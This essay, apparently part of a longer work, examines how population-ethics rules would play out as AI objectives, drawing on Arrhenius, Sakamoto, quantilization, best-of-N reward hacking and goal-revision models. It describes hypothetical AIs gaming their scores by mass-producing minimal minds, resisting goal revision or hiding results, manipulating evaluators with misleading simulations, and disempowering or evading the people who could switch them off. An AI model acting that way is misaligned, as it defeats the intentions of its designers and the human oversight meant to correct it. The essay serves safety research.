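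The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). A rule implies it if adding only people with negative welfare can be better than adding only people with positive welfare. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) notes that a critical-level rule needs a positive level to avoid the repugnant conclusion and a level of zero to avoid the sadistic conclusion, so no level avoids both. The paper proves a similar result for a much larger family of rules, including variable-value views, assuming that inequality within a group eventually becomes negligible as the population around it grows.

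Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, thought the name was unfair, because people who accept such a view would still regret that anyone had to suffer. But he could not see how the view could be true. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that the problem may be less serious for critical levels than it appears.

This problem is probably less serious for an AI that can choose to create nobody. Creating nobody changes the total by zero, which is better than −101 or −500, so the AI would not make a miserable mind to raise its score. The problem arises when the AI has to add someone. For example, if it needed workers for a factory that builds full emulations, and had to choose between 1,000 minimal experiencers and one overworked emulation in constant distress, it would choose the distressed emulation.

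Blackorby and colleagues accept a positive critical level because they consider the alternative worse. If adding anyone with a life worth living always made the outcome better, a few modest assumptions would lead to the repugnant conclusion. They also doubt the reason for wanting that principle, since someone who never exists cannot miss out on a good life. They do insist that adding a life with negative welfare must make the outcome worse if it affects nobody else. A positive critical level satisfies this condition but still allows the sadistic conclusion, because the condition compares adding a miserable person only with adding nobody, not with adding a crowd of mildly happy people.

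The programmers still have to choose a level. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2024) points out that low and high levels both cause problems. If the level is low, a large enough population just above it is better than any population of excellent lives, as happened with the improved version of C. If the level is high, a single life at the level is better than any number of lives slightly below it, so at a critical level of 50, one person with a welfare of 50 would be better than a trillion people at 49.

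Programmers who could not settle on one number could use a range. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga examine such rules in *The structure of critical sets*. Under one of them, a population is better than another only if it ranks higher at every level in the range. With a range from 1 to 1.5, both full and stripped emulations are better than minimal experiencers, but neither is better than the other, because their order changes within the range. The AI would need some other way to choose between them.

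### Minimum capacities and required goods

Programmers could also require particular abilities or goods, which would address the complaint that minimal minds lack most of what makes a life worth having. Whatever the requirement, the AI would look for a mind that barely meets it.

| Requirement | What the AI would make | What is arbitrary about the line |
|---|---|---|
| Memories that last at least a day | Minds that forget everything after 24 hours | A mind that forgets after 23 hours does not count, and nor does a person with severe amnesia |
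| The ability to form a goal and pursue it | Minds with one easy goal, such as sorting a short list | Newborn babies fail, while a simple software agent might pass |
| At least one close friend | Pairs of minds that know only each other | A contented hermit fails |
| An hour a week each of pleasure, learning and company | Minds that run for three hours a week and then pause | Someone with 59 minutes of company fails |

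These requirements could still make a big difference. If requiring memory and agency raised the resources needed for each qualifying mind from 1 unit to 200, the same resources would produce 5,000 minds instead of a million, and each would have a much fuller life. Requiring every good on a list also prevents the AI from making up for missing friendships with extra pleasure, which it could do if it added all the goods together. But a longer list excludes more real people, who would lose whatever protection the count gave them.

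Capacities alone do not make a life good. A mind with memories and friends can be miserable, and it can suffer in ways a simpler mind cannot, such as by grieving. Programmers would have to combine a minimum capacity with a welfare requirement.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, offers a more flexible standard based on five traits:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
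- the ability to deal with an open-ended environment
- the ability to learn and develop
- general intelligence

A system needs several of these traits, but not all, to count as a digital mind. An unintelligent system with a coherent personality could qualify if it learned from its surroundings, and so could an intelligent system with stable goals but no contact with the outside world. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows what future minds will be like. But an AI that used the traits as its minimum could choose whichever combination took the fewest resources. It would probably leave out general intelligence if that was the hardest trait to provide.

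Shiller looks only for the appearance of stable goals, so the gaming problem described earlier applies here too.

### Lexical thresholds

Under a critical level, enough modest lives above that level can outweigh a few excellent ones. Under a lexical threshold, by contrast, the AI first compares the total welfare of lives above the threshold and considers lower lives only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With a threshold of 50, one full emulation would be better than any number of stripped emulations or minimal experiencers.

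The AI would then look for minds with a welfare just above 50. If it could make an emulation with a welfare of 50 using 200 units, the budget would be enough for 5,000 of them, with a total welfare of 250,000. It would make these instead of the original full emulations, whose total welfare is 100,000. This might be acceptable, since someone with a welfare of 50 could have a very good life.

The treatment of people below the threshold is much harder to accept. If a billion people had a welfare of 49.9, the AI would take all their resources to create one person at 50. It would do this even for a tiny chance of creating that person, because no amount of welfare below the threshold could make up for losing that chance. Very small differences in welfare near the threshold would therefore decide how the AI treats people, and nobody can measure welfare that precisely.

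The Center for Reducing Suffering distinguishes lexical views with sharp thresholds from those without. One way to avoid a sharp threshold is to limit how much lives at each level of welfare can add. Suppose that n lives with a welfare of w are together worth

w × 1,000 × n / (n + 1,000)

A thousand full emulations are worth 50,000, while any number of minimal experiencers is worth at most 500 in total. But two lives at a welfare level of 99 are worth more than one at 100, so no slight drop in welfare makes a life negligible.

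An AI could defeat this formula by giving every minimal experiencer a slightly different level of welfare. Each would then be the only life at its level, and a million of them would be worth almost 500,000. Grouping similar levels would prevent this, but the programmers would have to decide where each group ended, and small differences would still matter at those boundaries.

### Graded weights

A different approach is to count every mind but give simpler ones less weight. Shiller does this by rating a system on each of the five traits, with 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high. The ratings add up to a number s between 5 and 15, and the system's degree of mindedness is

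s² / 225

A system with the highest rating on every trait scores 225/225, or 1. The lowest possible score is 25/225, or one ninth. Shiller squares the sum because the traits reinforce each other. For example, an intelligent system can use its ability to explore an environment in more complex ways.

Shiller offers the score as a way to estimate how many digital minds there will be, not as a goal. The estimates reach hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with wide uncertainty. Giving simple chatbots too much weight would make a forecast too high, but if an AI were maximizing the weighted count, the same mistake could lead it to make simple chatbots in huge numbers.

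Nine minds with the lowest score add as much to the count as one with the highest, so the AI favours the lowest-scoring mind whenever it needs less than a ninth of the resources that the highest-scoring mind needs. Suppose A scores 1, B has a trait sum of 8 and C has a trait sum of 5. The weighted counts are 1,000 for A, about 28,400 for B and about 111,100 for C, so the AI makes minimal experiencers, just as it would if every mind counted equally.

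The programmers could make the weights steeper by raising the sum to a higher power. With the seventh power, C's weight falls to 1/2,187, and a million minimal experiencers count as only 457 full minds. But 100,000 stripped emulations count as about 1,227, so the AI makes those instead. To prevent this, the weights would have to fall at least as fast as the resources needed, for every design the AI could find, including ones the programmers had never considered.

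Graded weights avoid excluding someone entirely because of a small difference. They also give the AI some credit for improving a mind. Their weakness is that any system the AI rates low on all five traits still earns one ninth of a point. Reducing this lowest weight to zero would bring back a filter.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Every rule so far has an implication that many people would reject. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any welfare-based ranking of populations that meets three seemingly reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications, so the problem is not just that we haven't thought of the right rule. He doubts that the solution depends on exactly where we draw the line between positive and negative welfare.

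*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) uses weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. No ranking of populations can satisfy all five. Each row of the table includes a rule that breaks that row's condition.

| Condition | Roughly what it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | An equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other | A head count |
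| General non-extreme priority | Raising enough people from very low to very high welfare can make up for a slight loss to one other person | Always putting the worst-off person first |
| Non-elitism | If enough people would otherwise be much worse off, it is at least as good to put everyone slightly below the top as to keep one person at the top | A lexical threshold |
| Weak non-sadism | Some amount of misery is so bad that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding it | A positive critical level |
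| Weak quality addition | Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living | The total view |

A head count breaks the first condition because it ranks a miserable population equally with a happy one of the same size, as long as everyone passes the test. The conflict among the five conditions is harder to see. The proof repeats the modest trade-offs in the second and third conditions many times and combines them with the other conditions to reach a contradiction.

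Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Weak quality addition replaces the requirement to avoid it with a requirement to avoid what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, in which a population of excellent lives is worse than one that combines terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living. In the running example, 1,000 full emulations have a total welfare of 100,000. A thousand stripped emulations in agony, each with a welfare of −100, and 500,000 minimal experiencers together have a total welfare of 150,000, so the total view ranks the second population higher.

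Some people reject the second condition. Knutsson, for example, objects that most of the theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's negative welfare. He thinks such trade-offs are immoral, so a theory isn't defective for forbidding them. But an AI whose goal gave happiness no weight against suffering might painlessly kill everyone to prevent future suffering, as in the cases described earlier.

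Others deny that a finite series of slight steps connects an excellent life with a drab one. If they are right, a lexical rule could meet all of the conditions. Their view helps less in practice, because our actions always have some chance of leading to different populations, and similar theorems about gambles hold without the finite series.

### Avoiding both conclusions

Sakamoto shows that a rule can avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions while treating everyone impartially, favouring improvements that harm nobody and approving of transfers from the better off to the worse off. One such rule gives a population of n lives the value

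V = f(Σ g(wᵢ)) + (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

The function g can give extra weight to the worst off, and f rises with the total but never passes a fixed limit. The last term is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, with any negative welfare treated as zero. If g leaves welfare unchanged and f is the arctangent, which stays below 1.58, the full emulations score about 101.6, the stripped ones 3.6 and the minimal experiencers 2.1, so an AI following this rule would make full emulations.

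The drawback is that one neutral life can remove most of a population's value. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so adding one person with zero welfare to the full emulations lowers their score from about 101.6 to below 1.6. A million minimal experiencers would then rank higher. Sakamoto imagines a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people that loses most of its value in the same way, and no improvement in their lives could make up for the loss.

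The rule also stops protecting against minimal minds if anyone in the population has a welfare of zero or less. The geometric mean is then zero whatever the AI does, so the ranking depends only on f, which always rises with the total. With g as above, the rule ranks populations exactly as the total view does, so the AI makes minimal experiencers. If the population includes everyone who has ever lived, it almost certainly already contains a life with a welfare of zero or less.

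Sakamoto describes another rule that first compares the welfare of everyone at or below zero and considers happy people only to break a tie. It avoids this flaw, but it implies that no gain to happy people can outweigh adding one slightly unhappy person. Sakamoto finds the implications of both rules unacceptable.

A third rule always prefers the smaller population. It avoids stricter versions of both conclusions and meets the same standards of impartiality and fairness. This rule is the reverse of a head count, and Sakamoto does not consider it a serious option either. An AI with this goal would aim for as few people as possible, which shows how little protection a list of formal conditions can offer.

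The more promising rules require a compromise. Sakamoto suggests either accepting that enough lives just above a critical level can outweigh excellent ones, or giving up independence, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence how we rank the options. *The axiomatic approach to population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) describes modified critical-level rules that avoid the repugnant conclusion and give priority to lives worth living, but these also break an independence condition. An AI following a rule that violates independence might change what it builds because of animals that died millions of years ago, as it could on the average view.

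### What this means for AI objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the theorems are a practical problem for any AI that makes important decisions about people's lives. Eckersley's examples include autonomous weapons and systems that allocate doctors' time. If such a system ranks every possible population, Arrhenius's 2000 theorem implies that its ranking must have at least one of six unwelcome features. Two are the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The others are:

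- preferring a less equal population of the same size with lower total and average happiness
- preferring a population in which everyone is less happy than their counterpart in another of the same size
- treating the addition of a group as bad but the addition of a larger, worse-off group as better
- holding that no number of excellent lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare

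Learning the goal from human feedback does not remove the problem. People who compare outcomes two at a time can judge each outcome in a series better than the one before it, but also judge the first better than the last. If the AI has to turn these judgments into a single ranking, it must overrule some of them.

Combining several goals does not remove the problem either. Suppose the AI's score is total welfare plus 1,000 times average welfare. With a budget of 1,000 units, one full emulation scores 100,100 and a thousand minimal experiencers score 1,000. With 1,000,000 units, the full emulations score 200,000 and the minimal experiencers score 500,500. The average strongly affects the score while the population is small, but hardly affects it once the AI can make a very large population. Eckersley warns that a balance that seems right for today's population could fail in this way after technology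 changes.

Programmers could accept one of the unwelcome features. Eckersley considers this irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept, and instead proposes that important systems be uncertain about some comparisons.

The theorems cover all possible populations, including those no AI could create, so they do not show that every ranking is equally dangerous. Programmers could try to pick a rule whose worst implications the AI is unlikely to encounter, but they would need to know which minds it could make and how much welfare each would have.

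## Goals that do not maximize a head count

A maximizer looks for the highest-ranked population it can make, so it finds whatever flaws the ranking has. Programmers could instead give the AI no credit for new lives, let it settle for less than the highest score, or keep changing its goal as they see the results.

### Helping people who already exist

Shulman and Bostrom quote a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Philosophers call views of this kind person-affecting. On a strict version, we have duties only to people who exist and no moral reason to create anyone else. If E is a list of everyone alive when the programmers switch the AI on, and w(x) is the welfare of person x, the AI's score is

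V = Σ w(x), for every x in E

A minimal experiencer made the next day is not on the list, so a million of them would add nothing.

The drawback is that the AI would have little reason to care what happens after the people on the list have died. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and perhaps a reason not to if it would make people now alive any worse off. The AI would care about later generations only as much as the people on the list did. It would also ignore newcomers' suffering. If a million miserable digital workers could make the people on the list slightly better off, the AI would create them.

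Asymmetric views correct this by counting bad new lives against an outcome. Some of them also let good new lives offset bad ones until total welfare reaches zero, after which more good lives add nothing. This again gives an AI a limited reason to create minimal minds. Suppose the future contains unavoidable suffering that totals −100,000 in welfare. The AI could offset it with 1,000 full emulations, using 1,000,000 units of its budget, or with 200,000 minimal experiencers, using 200,000 units. It would make the minimal experiencers and then stop.

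Programmers could also count everyone but give existing people extra weight. Suppose using 1,000 units to help an existing person would raise that person's welfare by 50, or 0.05 per unit. Minimal experiencers produce 0.5 per unit, so the AI would help the existing person only if that person's welfare counted more than ten times as much as a newcomer's. If the AI found a more efficient mind, the weight would have to be higher.

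The programmers must also decide whether to update the list. If they never do, a conscious digital mind that a company creates next year gets no protection. If they add every new mind, the AI still gains nothing by creating minds, but anyone else who creates a billion minds can redirect most of the AI's help.

Even with a fixed list of people, the AI would be maximizing something. It could put everyone on the list into a bliss loop, if the recordings counted as the same people. Running their minds on faster hardware would also count because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the extra years of experience go to someone who already exists. The AI could save resources by trimming each upload to the minimum that still counted as that person, and the test for being on the list would then become a test of personal identity.

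Some AI systems may end up with a person-affecting view without anyone choosing it. Eckersley points out that if a system learns its goal by pooling people's preferences, it can learn only from people who exist, which could lead to a "dictatorship of the present."

### Stopping at ten billion

Another option is to cap the target. For example, the AI could score 1 if at least ten billion flourishing humans exist and 0 otherwise. An eleventh billion would not raise its score, so the AI would have no reason to fill the galaxy with minds just to raise the count.

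But the AI can never be certain that it has reached the target, and its expected score is the probability that it has. It can nearly eliminate some doubts by making extra minds. If each mind had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the AI would need about 10.1 billion minds to get ten billion working ones on average. The number of failures would typically vary by only about 10,000, so another 100,000 minds would make a shortfall almost impossible.

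Other doubts could lead to much more extreme behaviour. The AI's sensors might be faulty, its design for the minds might not count as human, or someone might switch the minds off. It could respond by checking its count endlessly, building ten billion minds of each of several designs, and disarming anyone who might interfere. If these steps raised the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, they would raise its expected score, and the goal would include no penalty for taking them.

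Eckersley thinks programmers could probably avoid this by rounding the estimated probability or by penalizing the AI slightly for extra actions and resources. If the AI rounds to the nearest percent, 99.6 and 99.99 both become 100, so it neither gains nor loses by taking extra precautions. Rounding therefore permits a modest plan without favouring it. A penalty for using resources favours modest plans, but it also favours minimal minds. Ten billion minimal experiencers would use 10 billion units, compared with 10 trillion for the same number of full emulations. The AI could reduce the penalty further by replacing existing people who used more resources than a minimal mind.

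A satisficing AI accepts the first plan it finds that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success, so its choice depends on how it searches. If it considers the plans with the shortest descriptions first, it will reach "copy this small program ten billion times" long before a plan for ten billion varied lives. Minimizing plan length in one step of the search is enough to produce an extreme result, even though the AI does not maximize its score.

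A satisficer might also delegate its task to a maximizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. An AI that needs a plan with a 99.9 percent chance of success could build a second AI to make that chance as high as possible.

### Sampling from ordinary plans

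The announcement describes quantilization, an alternative by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. The AI starts with a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people might choose, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10 percent when q = 0.1.

If D(a) is the probability of plan a in the base distribution, a quantilizer chooses each plan in the top fraction with probability

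Q(a) = D(a) / q

and never chooses the others. A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which may be zero but not negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

When q is 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the AI picked a plan from the base distribution. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought to measure.

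Suppose one in a million of the plans people might choose would lead to the mass production of minimal minds. A maximizer would find such a plan and carry it out. The table gives the highest possible probability that a quantilizer would choose one.

| Fraction of plans the AI samples from | Highest chance of choosing the harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
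| Top 0.01 percent | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.0001 percent | Certain |

A smaller fraction gives the AI better plans by its own measure but weakens the protection.

The LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* is about excluding the highest-scoring plans as well as the low-scoring ones. An AI could sample plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles and ignore the top 1 percent. This might work well for a head count, because plans that mass-produce minimal minds would score far higher than ordinary ones. It would fail if such plans made up more than 1 percent of the base distribution, since some would then fall below the 99th percentile, where the AI could still choose them.

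When an AI samples from the top-scoring 1 percent of a base distribution of plans, the result depends mostly on that distribution. Today, people who want more flourishing humans might propose better medical care or cheaper housing, and almost nobody would propose a data centre full of minimal minds. If companies routinely made digital minds, such plans would be ordinary. If they made up 2 percent of the base distribution and outscored everything else, the AI would always choose one of them. A good base distribution can also stop the AI from building a maximizer, as long as people would rarely build one.

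The guarantee weakens quickly when the AI makes many decisions. Choosing one complete plan from the top 1 percent can make that plan at most 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. If the AI instead chooses 100 actions in a row, each from the top 1 percent, a particular sequence could become 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, times as likely. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that such a sequence soon stops resembling familiar human behaviour. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty within the AI's reward. It shows that the AI can choose a policy that depends only on the current situation, and gives an efficient way to calculate one. The method generalizes an earlier one for repeated decisions that assumed the harms were independent.

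In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simulated games with deliberately misleading scores. One version of each system imitated human players, one maximized the score, and others imitated only the highest-scoring human attempts. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

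On the true objective, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. In two of the games, they did somewhat worse than imitating the players without any selection. In the third, Hopper, a quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but only when it imitated the top 1 percent of attempts. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization beat the baselines, but it beat only the maximizers in all three games.

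Carey also shows that a limit on harm does not always guarantee good overall performance. Human plans might turn out well on average mainly because some low-scoring plans bring huge benefits that the score leaves out. The high-scoring plans, which a quantilizer chooses, could still do serious harm. The guarantee therefore requires a limit on how much the score can underestimate a plan. This matters for a head count because it gives no credit for making anyone's life better.

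### Searching harder with a flawed score

Language-model developers use a related method called best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A harmful answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so the chance of returning it is at most N times the chance of getting it in a single try. Best-of-10 sampling therefore has the same limit as sampling from the top 10 percent.

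*From Curiosity to Caution* explains that performance can fall as the number of samples, N, increases, because the system begins to select answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) also study this problem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. One remedy is to stay closer to the model's ordinary answers, but Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) warn in *Best-of-Tails* that too much caution can prevent the system from finding very good answers. They propose adjusting how cautious the system is according to how common extreme scores are.

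El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give a more general account in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They study the gap between a true goal and the measure used in its place, and prove that the effect of strong optimization depends on how common very large gaps are. If the gaps are nearly always small compared with the differences in true value, the highest-scoring options are mostly good. If huge gaps are common enough, the highest-scoring options mostly have huge gaps, and more optimization is either useless (the "weak" form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the "strong" form). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this result to AI safety.

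The number of people helped may be a reasonable guide to how much good a housing programme does. But a plan that creates a million minimal experiencers has a head count of a million, even though it may have almost no value to whoever wrote the goal. An AI that compares a few ordinary plans may never encounter this gap between count and value, but one that searches billions of unusual plans probably will.

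### Revising the goal as results appear

People could also watch what the AI does and change its goal before the AI goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model of a robot whose goal includes only some of the things a person cares about. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and keeps the goal, changes it, or switches the robot off.

This is not enough by itself, because the robot could do enormous damage to something its goal leaves out, for a tiny gain in its score, before the next check. The only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately, which also means no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so that it reduces other things only when this helps its goal.

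Under that assumption, the person should choose the things that currently matter most for the resources they use. The model measures this with the sensitivity of each attribute i:

sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much the person gains from slightly more of it, divided by how much of the world's limited capacity the increase uses. If the goal includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small efficient change that raises the robot's score also makes the person better off.

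In their content website example, total utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue is 1, engagement quality is 3, diversity is 6 and community well-being is 7, for a total of 17. Sensitivity here is 1/(2sᵢ), so the lowest attributes have the highest sensitivities, and the designers should tell the system to raise revenue and engagement. Once these have caught up with diversity, the designers need to change the goal, or the system will eventually sacrifice diversity and well-being, as Theorem 1 implies.

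The revised goals guarantee improvement but do not necessarily lead to the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process would reach the best outcome if the robot could also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designers would then repeatedly ask it to trade off the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive. On the website, all four attributes would end at 5, for a total of 20. In practice, it is very hard to make a system leave unchanged the many things nobody has written down.

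With a population-count goal, the programmers could see the first few thousand minimal minds, realize the mistake and tighten the membership test, if they noticed in time. The model requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often people check, but copying software is fast. If a population doubled every hour, one mind would become almost 17 million in a day, given enough hardware. The programmers might also be unable to undo the mistake, because deleting minds that turned out to be conscious could be wrong.

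The AI must also allow the revision. If it expected a stricter test to reduce its count from 1,000,000 to 1,000, its current goal would give it a strong reason to prevent the change or hide the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that people would have to keep the robot from interfering, but they assume this in their model.

### Uncertain goals

Eckersley would make the AI itself unsure which outcomes are better. One version uses a partial ordering, which lets the AI judge that one population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another. This avoids the contradictions behind the impossibility theorems only if the AI leaves at least two comparisons open in each set of conflicting principles. If it left only one open, the others would settle it.

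Another version gives the AI a probability that one outcome is better than another. Here too Eckersley proves a minimum amount of uncertainty. Suppose four principles rank four populations in a circle, so that any single ranking violates at least one principle. The four probabilities of violation must then add up to at least 100 percent, so at least one must be 25 percent or more. With n principles, this minimum is 1/n.

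Eckersley suggests that an uncertain AI could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. For example, the AI might be 60 percent confident that a thousand full emulations are better than a million minimal experiencers, and 40 percent confident of the reverse. If the required margin were 30 percentage points, it would ask for supervision, because the lead is only 20 points.

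If the AI multiplied each theory's score by the probability that the theory was right, a theory with enormous scores could dominate the rest. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would put all resources into creating new minds, even if this was probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing people.

Eckersley also connects certainty with the pursuit of power. Nearly any specific, open-ended goal will have opponents, so a powerful AI that is certain of its goal may try to disempower them. The danger is obvious with a population-count goal, since the people an AI planned to replace would resist. Eckersley conjectures that AIs with uncertain goals would not disempower others unless those others were a probable threat to a wide range of goals. Nobody has proved this, and the exception could be large, because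 people who can switch an AI off threaten almost everything it might want to do.

### Scoring people's reactions

Aliman and Kester argue that the murderous ways of making "all people flourish" described earlier score well partly because the goal leaves out how the people writing it feel about the result. They propose scoring the whole change from the present to the future, including how people today react to it.

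Aliman and Kester use the repugnant conclusion to illustrate how rankings of populations can depend on the evaluators' state of mind. Most people today would prefer to move towards the smaller, happier population. People already living in the vast one might be appalled by that choice, because moving to the smaller one could involve a mass extinction or genocide. Aliman and Kester argue that Arrhenius's impossibility theorem does not apply to rankings of this kind.

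This would penalize most plans for minimal minds, because people today would hate to see such minds replace them. But people are poor at predicting how they would feel about unfamiliar futures. Aliman and Kester suggest using virtual reality to let people experience possible futures before judging them, and updating the goal as society and science change. The ratings would depend heavily on what people experienced. Someone who spent a minute living as a minimal mind might give that future the highest rating, but not someone who watched such a mind replace their family.

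An AI that maximized favourable reactions would also have a reason to influence them, for example by showing people a misleading simulation. If new minds joined the evaluators, the AI could create billions that approved of everything. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that the goal would only ever be an approximation, because nobody could evaluate all possible futures, and that malicious people might tamper with it.

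### Limits on creating digital minds

Governments could limit the creation of digital minds instead of changing the AI's goal. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably restrict reproduction, since any welfare system would otherwise soon run out of money. They suggest that similar rules for digital minds could be fair, provided we would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities.

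Creators could be required to post a bond large enough to meet a new mind's lifetime needs. This could prevent people from creating minds and then abandoning them, but it would do little to discourage minimal minds, because a mind that needs a thousandth as much as another would require a thousandth of the bond.

A quota of permits would have more effect. Suppose the law allows an AI with 1,000,000 units to create 1,000 minds. An AI that maximizes a head count would score 1,000 whether it made full emulations, stripped ones or minimal experiencers, so trimming would no longer raise its score, but it would still have no reason to prefer full emulations. An AI that maximizes total welfare would prefer them, because their total welfare is 100,000, compared with 2,000 for the stripped emulations and 500 for the minimal experiencers.

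Mass-produced minds could also disrupt elections and public spending. If every digital mind had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with their copies, so someone with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. An equal basic income would be harder to protect, because fast-growing digital populations could push it below what a human needs to survive, though it might still be enough for a digital mind.

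Restrictions like these would have to last even after digital minds outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement. They acknowledge that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong. They also point out that a programmer, unlike a parent, may have no natural default to leave in place and may have to choose some preferences.

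Laws would probably work best against companies and against AIs that cannot yet evade them. Permits would do little to restrain an AI capable of taking over the hardware. Even a well-enforced quota would need an agreed way to count minds, or a company could register a thousand separate minds as one.

### Whether a capable AI would know what people meant

A capable AI might know that the people who asked for more flourishing humans did not want a data centre full of minimal minds. Bostrom replies that knowing this would not change the AI's goal. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know what legislators meant and still use a loophole, because the lawyer works for the client.

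This reply does not apply to a system that developers have successfully trained to do what people mean, because it does not pursue the literal count. Asked to maximize the number of flourishing humans, it might ask what the person had in mind or suggest better maternity care. If AI systems continue to develop in this direction, the thought experiment would describe a real system only if someone deliberately chose a fixed head count as its goal or made a serious mistake in training.

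Training a system to follow intentions still requires a measure, however. Developers often use a reward model to score how well an answer matches what people wanted, and the best-of-N results show that searching too hard for high scores can make the answers worse. A system is unlikely to find the largest errors in such a model when it writes one ordinary reply, but would be much more likely to find them if it compared billions of plans for the future of humanity.

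The person who asked for flourishing humans may also never have thought about the borderline cases, which leaves the AI no intention to follow. It would then do better to ask than to guess. Someone else might have considered those cases carefully and concluded that more minds are always better, however minimal each one is. An AI that followed that person's intentions would mass-produce minimal minds.
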